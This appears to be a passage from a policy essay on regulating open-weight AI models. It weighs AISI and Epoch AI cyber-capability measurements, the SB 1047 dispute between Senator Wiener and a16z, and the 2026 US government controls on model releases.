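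The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly the baseline moves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran longer exercises, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these exercises, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treated these results as weaker evidence. Overall, it estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

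This gap gives a rough idea of what withholding a model achieves. If a developer released an open model as capable as the best closed one, everyone would have those abilities perhaps four to seven months sooner. The marginal risk is the extra harm people would do in that time. AISI points out that defenders use those few months to prepare. The estimate therefore supports Casado's case against restricting models that lag behind the frontier, but weakens his case against restricting an open model at the frontier.

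Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as Claude Mythos Preview, is the hardest case for him. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model exploits known flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

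Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the rise may partly reflect people looking harder. In curl, a heavily audited software project, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

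Skeptics had some support in May 2026, when Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* reported that the early fears were looking exaggerated and that security specialists were reacting in a more measured way. But Anthropic was limiting access to selected organizations that month, so the lack of a disaster is weak evidence of what would have happened if anyone could have downloaded the weights.

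Epoch AI concluded that wide access to such abilities would probably create a new situation in cybersecurity, in which defenders would have to patch flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. That comes close to meeting even Casado's stricter definition, a risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. It also undermines the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to automated flaw detection in 2024, when they assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. It is uncertain how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

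## Whether the law should govern models or their uses

The third claim a16z makes is that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate models. The firm would therefore object to a law that stopped a developer from publishing an open model, even if the model clearly added serious risk.

### The investors' alternative

The investors want "zero liability at the model layer". Someone who used a model to attack a hospital would be liable for the attack, but the model's developer would not. Governments would spend on defence instead of supervising developers. Y Combinator took the same position in a June 2024 letter also signed by about 140 startups. It wrote that responsibility belongs "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*), and that developers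 often can't predict what people will do with a model.

In its August 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks, so a further law aimed at the technology would add little. The firm also wrote that American regulation of technology usually starts when a company offers a product to consumers, which leaves companies free to research and publish before then.

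Regulating uses works well for many harms. Fraud and fake sexual images, for example, leave victims who can complain, and the police can often find the offender. A rule about uses also covers small models used in high-risk settings, which Newsom complained SB 1047 would not cover.

Regulating only uses works badly for rare and very large harms. Criminal law acts after the attack and deters only people who fear punishment. Some attackers expect to die, and others live in countries that won't extradite them. Few could compensate thousands of victims, and under zero liability the developer wouldn't have to. Once the weights are public, nobody can cut off an attacker's access to the model, so the best time for the law to prevent the harm is before release.

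When the possible harm is severe, governments often both punish harmful acts and restrict access to the tools used to commit them. Murder is a crime, for example, but they also restrict who can buy explosives. Andreessen Horowitz's list of existing crimes shows that the worst uses of AI are already illegal, but not that the threat of punishment is enough to prevent them.

NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July 2026 open letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is plausible for hacking, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it and send the fix to everyone. Amodei doubts that it holds for biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the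 American program that developed and distributed COVID-19 vaccines.

### Databases and modified cars

Safety researchers worry because a language model can work out why an experiment failed, and so supply skill that the user lacks. Midha's comparison of models with databases leaves this out, since a database only returns what somebody put into it. The March 2026 trial came close to testing the comparison directly. Novices who had only internet search, which gives access to more stored information than any single database, did far worse than those with AI models.

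Opponents of SB 1047 also compared AI models to cars. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* likened the bill to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist". The analogy works because the robbers could have used any car, so Ford's made no difference. But SB 1047 excluded harms that came from publicly accessible information, and the final version covered only harms that the model had caused or "materially enabled". A developer would therefore have had a good defence if its model was as easy to replace as the Mustang.

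In the investors' analogy, a buyer modifies a car and then hurts someone, and nobody blames the manufacturer. That seems fair if the manufacturer couldn't have expected the change. But developers of open models know in advance that some users will retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. Carmakers must also meet safety standards before they sell a car, and they can recall it afterwards. And unlike a modified car, a modified model is a file that anyone can copy.

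### Perjury and civil liability in SB 1047

In the dispute over SB 1047, both sides applied these arguments to a specific bill. Wiener answered Y Combinator and a16z in a letter of 1 July 2024, and a16z replied on 2 August.

Critics and supporters of the bill first argued over whether it could send developers to prison. The June version required a senior officer of the company to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener rightly called this a scare tactic, since perjury means knowingly lying under oath and a wrong prediction isn't a lie.

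a16z had said, more carefully, that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases". Andreessen Horowitz conceded in August that perjury requires willfulness, but still warned that officers might face prosecution for leaving out some dire consequence, however unlikely. An officer who honestly hadn't thought of it would not have committed perjury. The firm had a better point about paperwork: lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, and the state would learn little from the result. Later that month legislators removed the perjury clause and kept only civil penalties for false statements, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

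Both sides overstated their case on civil liability. Wiener wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that his bill added only a narrow power for the Attorney General to sue if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But on any ordinary reading, the June text created new liability. It also let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe, and the possible penalties included deletion of the model and a fine of up to 10% of its development cost, excluding labor.

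a16z argued that existing law exposes software developers to little risk, because their contracts with users usually bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss". That rule has little to do with mass casualties. A person injured in an attack has lost more than money, and probably never signed a contract with the developer.

### Startups and other people's modifications

Wiener wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and therefore no startups. a16z called the threshold "largely meaningless", noting that several startups it had funded had each raised well over $100 million. A startup can raise that much without spending it on computing for one model, but the bill would have applied to any startup that did, so Wiener's "not startups" was too absolute.

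Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold, but it used the wrong threshold. Its examples were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, each of which had taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The threshold for a new model was 10^26 operations, and Wiener had written that no public model had reached it.

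The firm's argument about the cost of fine-tuning was stronger. Under the version it criticized, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a developer, no matter how much it had spent. One of the bill's sponsors estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. At that rate, the fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, which few startups could afford in 2024, but computing gets cheaper. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum.

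a16z went wrong again when it claimed that anyone who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law". The safety duties fell on developers, and both the June text and the final one limited that word to people who trained the original model or fine-tuned it on a very large scale. A startup that lightly adapted an open model owed nothing.

The original developer carried the burden instead, and this was the critics' strongest objection. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that strongly favored the bill, gave it some support. Under the June text, a developer had to guarantee the safety of copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The analysts wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". They cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens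 (short pieces of text). OpenAI says fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the analysts put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone could therefore start to change such a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth as much text as it was trained on.

The final bill eased this burden. It required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's own creation or release of the model hadn't caused or materially enabled. It also contained what looks like a drafting error. In the text that LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces, the definition of a "covered model derivative" seems to leave out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which most needed a responsible party. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* interpreted the amendment as leaving responsibility for those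 copies with the original developer, but a court might have had to decide.

### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Opponents feared that this would outlaw open models, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

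The June definition listed "a covered model" separately from "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". On a16z's literal reading, "controlled by a developer" applied only to the derivatives, so a developer had to be able to shut down the covered model itself wherever it was running.

Another definition in the bill weakens that reading. An unmodified copy of a covered model counted as a derivative, so the duty didn't apply to a copy on a stranger's computer, which was outside the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill that way too. Wiener was probably right about what the bill meant, though a16z was right that the wording left room for dispute. The final text settled the matter by applying the phrase "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well.

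a16z's other objection was that hackers could exploit a kill switch much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. The committee's analysts had already explained that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware that runs the model, leaving the model itself unchanged.

Exempting downloaded copies removed a duty that developers could not have met, but it also meant that nobody could shut those copies down in an emergency. Safety therefore depended mostly on the decision to release a model. Wiener denied that his bill would "effectively ban open source releases", and for ordinary models he was right. For an open model with dangerous abilities and safeguards that users could strip out, the rule against unreasonable risk might well have amounted to a ban, as it was meant to.

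### Who gains

Each side accuses the other of arguing for its own profit. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the history of Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers made money from the ban. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that shut out startups and open-source competitors.

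Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the closed laboratories stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the largest companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but thought that restricting access might favor large AI companies.

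a16z has at least as much at stake. In August 2024 it had more than $35 billion in committed capital, besides its holdings in nearly 100 AI firms. Its trade association opposed SB 1047 too, in NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). As The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted of the July 2026 letter, NVIDIA sells chips to everyone and several other signatories build open models, so they all gain if open AI spreads.

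Interests predict positions less well than either accusation implies. Much of Big Tech opposed SB 1047, although Andreessen's theory implies that large companies would welcome it as a barrier to smaller rivals. Google and OpenAI both signed the July letter, although they sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as left alone in defending a business model that all three still depend on. Some opponents of SB 1047 came from outside the industry. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill was constructed.

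a16z had the same investments when it misread the threshold for new models as when it spotted a real flaw in the shutdown clause, so its financial motive doesn't show whether a particular claim is right. Motive is still a good reason to check what someone says. It matters most when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as a developer's tests of its own model. That is a reason to use independent testers, whichever side is right about the law.

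### The 2026 dispute over open weights

By the end of 2025, a16z had turned its position into a roadmap for federal legislation, which called for punishing harmful uses of AI. States would police such uses within their borders, and the federal government would take the lead on how companies develop models.

The argument changed in July 2026, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the best American systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the open letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Fortune (2026) listed a16z among the roughly 25 first signatories. Y Combinator also signed, as did companies a16z has invested in, including Databricks, Mistral and Replit. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

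They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and favored protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is close to a16z's own position, combined with Casado's demand for evidence. They didn't say whether a compulsory test before release would count as a premature restriction.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He rejected a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models because it would shield American AI firms from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means that a system pursues the aims its developers intended). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thought people should test whether open models are more dangerous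 instead of assuming the answer.

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, objected that this amounts to a ban on the best open models. Suppose an open model and a closed one are equally good at hacking. The closed model's developer can pass by citing filters, monitoring and identity checks. The open model's developer has none of these once the weights are released, so one model could be approved and the other blocked under the same rule. Masnick is right about that case. How many models the rule would affect depends on where the government sets the danger level and whether developers can build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Amodei cited early research on training methods that might help, but he didn't specify what should happen to a model that fails.

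Casado wants people to treat open source and Chinese AI as separate questions. Amodei largely agrees, since he thinks an open model's misuse risk is the same wherever it comes from. But enforcement would be difficult. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part. Until then, an American law could hold back an American open model while people went on downloading a Chinese one with the same abilities.

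### What the US government already does

The federal government has started to control releases without a law like SB 1047. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) traces how this happened. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

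a16z's complaint about vague rules applies more strongly here than it did to SB 1047. Under that bill, developers would have published their safety protocols, with some redactions, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court. In June 2026, by contrast, the government called its framework voluntary and in the same month made Anthropic withdraw two models, so a developer could not tell from the executive order what it was free to release.

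Export controls also work much better for closed models than for open ones. Anthropic could withdraw its models because it controlled access to them. If it had published the weights, the Commerce Department's order would have come too late.
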